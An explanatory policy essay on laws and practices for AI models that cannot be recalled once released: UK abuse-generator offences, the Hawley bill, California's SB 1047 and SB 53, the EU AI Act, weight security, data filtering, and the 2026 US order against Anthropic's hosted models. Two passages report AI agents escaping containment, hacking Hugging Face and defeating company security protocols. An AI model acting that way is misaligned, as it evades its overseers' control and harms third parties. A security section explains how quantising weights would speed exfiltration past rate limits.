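A developer that wants to know whether its model can produce abuse images may have to produce one, which is a crime. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government conceded that companies therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. The bill already let ministers authorise tests to investigate models built to generate such images. In November 2025, a Home Office minister proposed a wider testing defence that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

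Ministers create these defences by regulation and choose who may test. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images, as possible testers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that a company could use the results to "design out harmful outputs". The arrangement seems sensible, but an independent researcher without authorisation faces the same legal risk as before.

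Baroness Kidron and three other members of the Lords proposed rules that went beyond purpose-made generators. Their amendment, printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have required providers of online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use their services to create abuse images. Providers regulated under Britain's online safety law would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom. The generator provisions in the final Act do not include this duty.

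### Why the offence can work without recall

A recall fails if one determined person keeps a copy. A possession offence can still deter or punish many of the others. Suppose the police have a 5% chance each year of seizing a particular holder's devices for some unrelated reason. If the years are independent, the chance that they do so at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The 5% is invented, but the calculation illustrates how keeping a file becomes riskier over time. People can usually ignore a developer's letter asking them to delete a model and then forget about it, but under a possession law they continue to commit a crime for as long as they keep the file.

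How much such a law would deter people is unknown. It probably wouldn't deter many who already make abuse images, since they can already get ten years in prison for that in England. It might do more to discourage people who are only curious, and those who build or share these models in public, where investigators can see them.

The American case *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* shows how police can come to search a device. According to the government's account, as set out by Judge John Z. Lee (Lee, 2026), Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. In the messages, the user explained that he had made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home, laptop and phones under a warrant. They did not need to know who had downloaded Stable Diffusion, and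 a list of those people would not have helped them identify a suspect.

If British police found a purpose-made generator in a search like this, they could add a charge for possessing it. That charge would matter most if the suspect had deleted the images or not yet made any, so that police found only the model. When there are images, older laws are often enough. British prosecutors used these laws against Hugh Nelson, whose AI-generated pictures looked too much like cartoons to be treated as photographs, according to the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*.

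### Private copies and the limits of searching

The only way to find a private copy is to search the device. The Act gives border officers a new power to scan phones and computers, but they need reasonable grounds to suspect that a device holds abuse images. Because the scan checks for images, it could miss a traveller who carried only a model.

Even when investigators have the device, they may struggle to recognise the model. An offender could give it a generic name, as Civitai's archivists did, or quantise it so that it no longer matches a list of digital fingerprints. To show what a model was made for, investigators may need the training images, the prompts or a lot of its output.

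An American version of the offence could also conflict with the Constitution. On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected Anderegg's possession at home of obscene images that depicted no real child. The ruling left in place the charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. Lee wrote that the judges had "some concerns" about the older Supreme Court decisions they were following, but could not change them.

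In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. Gullon-Scott (2026) pointed out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive in Britain* that British law has no real counterpart to this US protection. A ban on possessing the model itself would raise a slightly different question, since a model is a tool and not an image, but defendants would surely cite the US ruling.

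### What the Hawley bill would have banned

Hawley introduced his bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, on 29 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. News outlets reported that people could go to prison under the bill for downloading DeepSeek.

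The bill would have banned "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It doesn't mention downloading or possession. Wilful violations would have carried the criminal penalties in US export-control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. People who broke the ban unintentionally could still have faced civil penalties.

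The bill defined "export" but not "importation". Downloading weights from a server in China would fit the ordinary meaning of importation fairly well, but downloading them from an American server is less clear, because someone else had already brought them into the country. A person who had the weights before the ban began would not have imported anything by keeping them. The reports therefore identified a real risk, but the bill did not ban possession, and copies already in the United States might have continued to circulate legally. The Commerce Department would have had to write regulations, which might have settled some of these questions.

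The bill's definitions were very broad. "Technology" included hard drives and memory chips made for running AI. "Artificial intelligence" included any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which on a literal reading covers a spreadsheet. The bill also banned exports of AI technology to China, with no stated exception for published weights. Under the bill, an American developer that posted a model publicly might have broken the law as soon as someone in China downloaded it.

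A separate part of the bill would have made it a crime for Americans to do AI research with Chinese companies or universities, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for organisations. It would also have added this crime to the offences that can lead to deportation under immigration law.

In its announcement, Senator Hawley's office called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting" model. Data harvesting is a reasonable worry about DeepSeek's hosted service but a poor reason to stop people downloading the weights and running them privately. Hawley also wanted to stop Americans helping Chinese AI development. The bans on exports, joint research and investment address that aim much more directly than a ban on downloads, though having fewer American users might also have somewhat reduced Chinese developers' influence.

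Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect.

The bill had no co-sponsors. A July 2026 copy of its LegiScan page showed no action after the day Hawley introduced it, when the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

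### How lawful use changes the cost of enforcement

The two measures differ most in how many harmless uses the banned models have. Few people have an innocent reason to keep a model built to generate child abuse images, and Britain can list most of the exceptions in a statute. But people use DeepSeek's models for programming, research and ordinary office work.

Suppose investigators get a list of everyone who downloaded a model and search all of their devices. If h is the share of holders who would do something harmful with it, then

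harmless people searched per harmful one = (1 − h) ÷ h

For a purpose-made abuse generator, the harmful share h might be 0.95, or about one harmless person for every 19 harmful ones. For a general language model it might be 0.001, and investigators would search 999 harmless people for each harmful one. Both shares are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the comparison. Making every download illegal would make those 999 people offenders without making any of them more dangerous.

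Harmless use is also harder for the police to detect. People who make abuse images often share them or contact children, which a platform or a victim may report. When someone uses a Chinese model to debug a website, nobody has a reason to report it. To catch that person, the government would need to obtain download records, monitor internet traffic or search devices without any other sign of a crime.

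A government could also enforce a broad ban only against companies, which keep records and have lawyers who tell them to comply. This would greatly reduce use of the models with few searches, but most of the reduction would be among law-abiding businesses, and criminals with copies at home could keep using them.

Britain took a different approach to "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of people. The Home Office's police guidance on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), concerns people who make or supply the tools, and the government's summary of the Act doesn't list possession. One reason may be that an adult can lawfully use such a tool on their own photograph.

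Language models with their safeguards removed would be even harder to ban in this way, because security professionals also use them and few of their makers build them specifically for crime. An offence limited to models made for crime would therefore miss most of them. If the offence covered all such models, it would also criminalise security professionals unless Parliament wrote an exception for them, and investigators could check whether the exception applied only by asking each holder what the model was for.

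## California's shutdown requirement and duties on developers before release

A ban on possession applies to people who already have a copy, but California's legislature tried to act much earlier, by regulating the developers of the largest models. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required those developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53.

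SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computing power. LLaMA wouldn't have come close. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, and the largest LLaMA model learned from 1.4 trillion tokens:

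6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

That is about 180 times below the threshold.

### How the shutdown duty shrank

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices" in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It didn't specify which person. If the phrase meant anyone, a developer would have needed a way to shut down every downloaded copy in the world. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* read the duty as applying only to copies still in the company's possession, and so dismissed the claim that the bill would ban open-source AI.

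Many opponents were not reassured. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the committee's analysis, complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, pointed out that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in the previous month. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which published open models itself, but he was right that no developer could take back files held by millions of people.

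By early June the bill limited the duty to computers held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models that people had received under a standard licence without individual negotiation, which is how most open-weight models are distributed. The Chamber of Commerce found this exemption hard to interpret.

The committee then rewrote the definition, and legislators tightened it again before the final vote in August. In the bill the California Legislature passed, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down all covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty clearly did not cover copies on other people's computers. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

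The amendment made the shutdown requirement possible to meet by no longer covering leaked copies. A developer whose weights had leaked could have complied by switching off its own servers, even if every leaked copy kept running.

Another provision would have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped someone from running a downloaded model on a very large rented cluster, but not on their own hardware.

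### The ban on dangerous releases

For open weights, the shutdown duty mattered less than SB 1047's restriction on release. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

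Before release, the developer would have had to test for these dangers, keep detailed records and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The tests would have had to cover what people might do to the model afterwards, such as removing its safeguards. This would have made open release harder to justify than hosting the same model, since a developer can keep the safeguards in place only if it hosts the model itself.

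The original developer was also responsible for many modified versions of its model. Under the committee's draft, responsibility passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only once they had used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount required for a model to be covered. The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over that much fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training, about 65 million times as many.

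Brooks objected that no open developer could promise a model would stay safe after skilled attackers spent $10 million modifying it. He also thought the duty to make a model's actions traceable would require surveillance of users. He overstated the first point somewhat, because the bill required "reasonable care" and not a guarantee. But a developer would have learned what counted as reasonable only in court, after releasing a model it couldn't take back.

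Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, warned in a letter to Wiener that businesses building on other people's models could suddenly lose access if the state's attorney general had a model shut down. At the time, the bill expressly allowed a court to order a shutdown or deletion, but the final version mentioned only injunctions in general.

### Newsom's veto

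Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings or with sensitive data, and he wanted regulation based more firmly on evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe.

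Newsom's veto message doesn't mention open weights or the shutdown duty, so the veto is not evidence that he accepted the open-source developers' objections. His point about small models does apply to leaks, since small models are the easiest to copy and run, but it is an argument for covering more models, which most of the bill's opponents did not want.

Senator Wiener responded in a statement from his office that the companies' voluntary commitments were "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

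### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to recommend a different approach. Wiener's next bill drew on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and its whistleblower protections. Most of the new law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

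| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop the copies it controls | No duty |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Security of weights | Reasonable protection, including against skilled and well-funded attackers | Large developers must publish their practices for unreleased weights and follow them |
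| Reporting stolen weights | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. SB 53's maximum fines are also much lower than those proposed in SB 1047. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to the public.

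SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders, and then to do what it has described. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could presumably comply with weak protections as long as it described them honestly.

The reporting rule is even weaker. If an employee posted a leading model's weights on 4chan, the developer wouldn't have to report the leak itself until someone died or was injured as a result. By then the files could have been circulating for months. SB 1047's rule would have been more useful, because officials could have learned of a serious leak within days and warned the sites hosting the files.

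Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53 because the definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases an open-weight model, but the state can't stop the release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found that California law set no safety standard a model had to meet before release. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), are also about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

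Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach. They argue that a law that first produces evidence is a sensible start, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may be the wrong ones, while waiting could leave people unprotected. They also want California to make sure that it is told about serious incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, and that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

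### The return of the kill switch

Newsom returned to the shutdown idea in September 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) introduced the advisers who would help with the order. The proposals included placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutoff for the most powerful models, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The state agencies' recommendations were due on 16 November.

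A shutoff makes sense for agents that misbehave on their developer's computers, which seems to be what worried Newsom. It would do nothing about a model whose weights other people have already downloaded.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights with adequate cybersecurity.

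Developers do not need approval from any European authority before releasing a model. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice must generally send the European Commission a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025.

The Act excuses developers of open-source models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which include the most capable ones. Because publication changes what security can achieve, the code requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. They needn't protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

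Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act provides for the withdrawal of models. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission these enforcement powers from August 2026.

Such a request could work within hours for a hosted model, but it is much less clear what it would accomplish for open weights. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return or the disabling of its use, which suggests that the developer has to try but doesn't have to succeed. Deleting the official page and asking users to delete their copies might be enough. That would reduce access to the weights without ending it, as happened when Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2.

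### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also limit the danger without any of these laws. One way is to host a model first, give more people access as problems come to light, and publish the weights last or not at all. The developer can reverse every stage before publication. OpenAI did a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing progressively larger models between February and November while it looked for misuse. The senators who wrote to Meta in 2023 raised this option when they asked whether researchers could have used LLaMA on Meta's own computers.

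OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". To see what an attacker might achieve, the company fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It published the weights in August after concluding that even this copy fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider this kind of modification.

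How much a hosted stage helps depends on its length. Suppose a serious flaw has a 2% chance of coming to light on each day of hosted use. The chance of finding it within 12 days is

1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 0.22

and within 90 days it is about 0.84. The 2% is invented, and some flaws appear only after people change the weights, which users of a hosted model usually can't do. A short hosted stage is still better than none, but it can easily become a formality.

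### Protecting weights against theft

Staged access fails if someone steals the weights during an early stage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways of attacking a developer and defines five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop the operations those states care about most. RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

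Many of RAND's recommendations are simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Meta did the opposite with LLaMA when it emailed download links to outside researchers.

Companies have more readily adopted the RAND security levels as targets than reported which level they have reached. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework matched dangerous capabilities to recommended RAND levels, but didn't say which level the company had reached. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security with its Claude Opus 4 model, mainly to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers. The measures included limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

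Such limits take advantage of the size of the files. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2 terabytes. If only 1 MB per second can leave unnoticed, copying it takes

2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

This gives the security team time to notice, but a thief who managed to quantise the weights to 4 bits before sending them would need only about six days.

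### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Security and staged access protect only weights the developer keeps. Filtering the training data affects every copy, including stolen ones, because a model can't easily provide information it never learned. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the study of open-weight risks discussed earlier.

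Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first removed documents about biological threats from the training data. Software flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and in one version of the filter a separate model checked the flagged documents so that harmless biology documents could be kept. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats than a model trained on the unfiltered data, with no noticeable loss in unrelated abilities.

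The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, as an attacker might. Encouragingly for open weights, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models could withstand when protected by earlier methods, which change a model after its main training.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example from a web search. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could build a weapon.

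Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried filtering on a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.17

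Moonshot put the weights online twelve days after the model's release.

Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than biology knowledge. Facts about particular pathogens appear in fairly few documents, but much of what someone needs to find a security flaw is ordinary programming knowledge. A developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model worse at ordinary software work, which is a large part of why people want the model. The two scores also don't measure how quickly someone could restore the lost ability by fine-tuning a downloaded copy.

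### What needs a regulator

A developer can adopt staged access, better security and data filtering on its own. The same is true of the ability to shut down a hosted model, which any competent provider already has. The developer pays for these measures and may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A company that doesn't want to pay will therefore probably adopt them only if the law requires it and someone enforces that law.

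Only a public authority can ban a dangerous release against the developer's wishes or force a withdrawal. A company can voluntarily tell the government that its weights were stolen, but it has a reason to keep quiet, and SB 53 requires it to report the theft only if someone gets hurt.

Some of these duties are also much easier to enforce than others. An inspector could test a shutdown switch by running a shutdown drill. To check a claim that training data was filtered, the inspector might have to search trillions of words that the developer considers a trade secret, or try to teach the model the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

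## How the United States treated hosted and downloadable models in 2026

California has no power to make a developer withdraw a model, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department effectively did so by barring foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's hosted models. Within hours, the company had disabled both for everyone. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Officials discussed many ways to discourage Americans from using it and rival Chinese models, but by mid-November they had adopted no restrictions.

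Officials issued the June order in response to a reported weakness in a hosted model's safeguards rather than to a leak, and Anthropic still controlled the weights. The order is good evidence of how much control a government can exert through a developer.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days before the order, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a much smaller group.

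The letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

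Anthropic had no reliable way to determine its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. Checking each user's passport would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's business briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee could also reach the models indirectly, through any company tool that sent requests to them. Anthropic's business customers would also have had to check their own staff and software.

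Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter applied to nearly all non-Americans.

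Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited. One was a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule for exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about those services. But the licence requirement applied to a Canadian lawyer as well as a Russian intelligence officer, and the firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

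The government didn't publish the letter. For the first four days, the public had to rely mostly on Anthropic's description, until Bloomberg printed the letter on 16 June.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

US export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country. The dispute was over whether Anthropic gives a foreigner any technology when they type a question and get an answer.

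In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein distinguished three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. Rozenshtein thought the weights were the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the weakness.

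Commerce could also argue that the model's answers are exports. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone attack a computer system might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models but didn't specify any kind of answer or identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

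That leaves access itself, which is the broadest theory and seems the weakest. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no underlying technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the department already had this power. (They may only have wanted to remove the doubt.)

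Commerce's best reply is probably that someone with enough access to a hosted model can copy part of its abilities without seeing the weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay compares this to partly reconstructing a program's source code from the finished program, which a skilled person can do. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export, so the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a hosted model an export either. The comparison is reasonable, though a court might decide that distillation is easier or more dangerous.

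The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which the essay calls a plausible defence for Anthropic. If this exemption covers weights, it would fit a published model much better than a hosted one. Export controls could then restrict an open-weight model less after its release than a model that never left its developer's computers.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any court ruled on them.

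### What Anthropic and the government disagreed about

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, that what testers had found by using it was minor, and that other public models could find the same things. It disagreed that this weakness justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases, because none can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around.

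David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a very different account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

Outsiders can't tell who was right, because neither side published enough evidence about the weakness. The quick settlement doesn't help much, because it would make sense whether Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or the problem had never been serious.

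The government's motives were in doubt as well. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, couldn't decide whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as a weapon.

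Anthropic wanted a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. The company objected that officials had used this power without such a law or process.

### The terms of return

On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), he credited the company with significant progress on the risks. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day.

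According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them proactively and cooperate with the government. The company described this cooperation as new testing before release, information sharing and joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

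It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession, because Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. HSF Kramer found that the company had also updated its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, a less noticeable change that may matter more. If officials send another order like this one, Anthropic may be able to block only foreigners, which would make the order less disruptive for Americans and therefore easier to issue.

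The order also put pressure on other developers to cooperate with the government, since they had watched a competitor lose all its users in an evening. An earlier executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June, had invited companies to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The review was voluntary, and the 2 June order expressly created no licensing requirement. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

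The June order worked completely as a recall, and no member of the public could use Fable 5 for two and a half weeks. It would not have affected a leaked copy.

### Why Kimi K3 was different

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Lawfare, a US site about law and national security, reported that independent rankings placed the model between first and third, although Moonshot said it trailed the most powerful proprietary models. Officials had worried about Fable 5's hacking abilities. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers jointly found Kimi K3's hacking abilities to be well below those of other leading models.

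Kimi K3 and Fable 5 make an imperfect comparison because K3 is downloadable and Chinese, while Fable 5 is hosted and American. K3 was a hosted model during the eleven days before the planned publication of its weights, but even then the Commerce Department couldn't have expected Moonshot to obey a letter. If the government ordered Nvidia to stop distributing an American open-weight model such as Nemotron, Nvidia would presumably comply, but everyone who had downloaded the files would keep them. With K3, the government could neither command the developer nor reach the copies.

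### The options officials considered

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that officials had considered several restrictions on Chinese models in 2025. According to ChinaTechNews' summary of that report, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the plans failed because other officials worried about innovation, but several of those opponents had since left. The administration now reportedly preferred a campaign of gradual discouragement, which one source called "slower and more durable" than a ban.

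The table covers those options and two that officials raised later.

| Option | Whom it would reach | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American firms that supply the Chinese developer | None directly |
| Host liability | American companies that host Chinese models | Hosts might stop running theirs |
| Supply-chain rules | Probably American businesses that use Chinese models | Could make some business use illegal |
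| Procurement limits | Federal agencies, perhaps their contractors | Agencies would stop using theirs |
| Official warnings | Anyone who takes the advice | None, unless users choose to stop |
| Sanctions | The Chinese developer and those who deal with it | None directly |
| Compulsory disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Use continues, but publicly |

The Entity List is a trade blacklist kept by the Commerce Department. Axios's source said that adding Chinese AI laboratories to it would effectively cut off American access without a licence. This is a bit puzzling, because the list restricts exports of US goods and technology, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026), and a person who downloads K3 receives a model from Moonshot but sends it almost nothing. A listing could still deter companies from using Chinese models, and it would make it harder for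 Moonshot to buy American technology for its next model. But as of June, the government hadn't updated the list since the previous October, and it had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with China.

Making hosts liable would probably have had a much larger effect. Under this proposal, American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Few providers could honestly guarantee that, so many would have stopped. Suppose that 80% of American use of a Chinese model goes through American hosts, and that a quarter of those users would switch to a foreign host or their own hardware if the American hosts stopped. Use would then fall by

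0.80 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

or 60%, without anyone deleting a file from a private computer. Both figures are invented, and as with any ban enforced mainly against companies, most of the fall would probably come from ordinary businesses.

Commerce's draft supply-chain rules might have suited Chinese models better than export controls do. The Harvard essay rejects an existing presidential order on foreign threats to American communications technology as a basis for the action against Anthropic, partly because the order was designed for imports. That focus on imports would make the order a better fit for K3. It is unclear whether the draft rules would have covered a company that downloaded the weights before the rules took effect.

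Limits on government purchasing are the easiest to enforce because the government only has to control its own conduct. It apparently was not yet doing so by September. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which carries a Reuters report, mentions that a federal website used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

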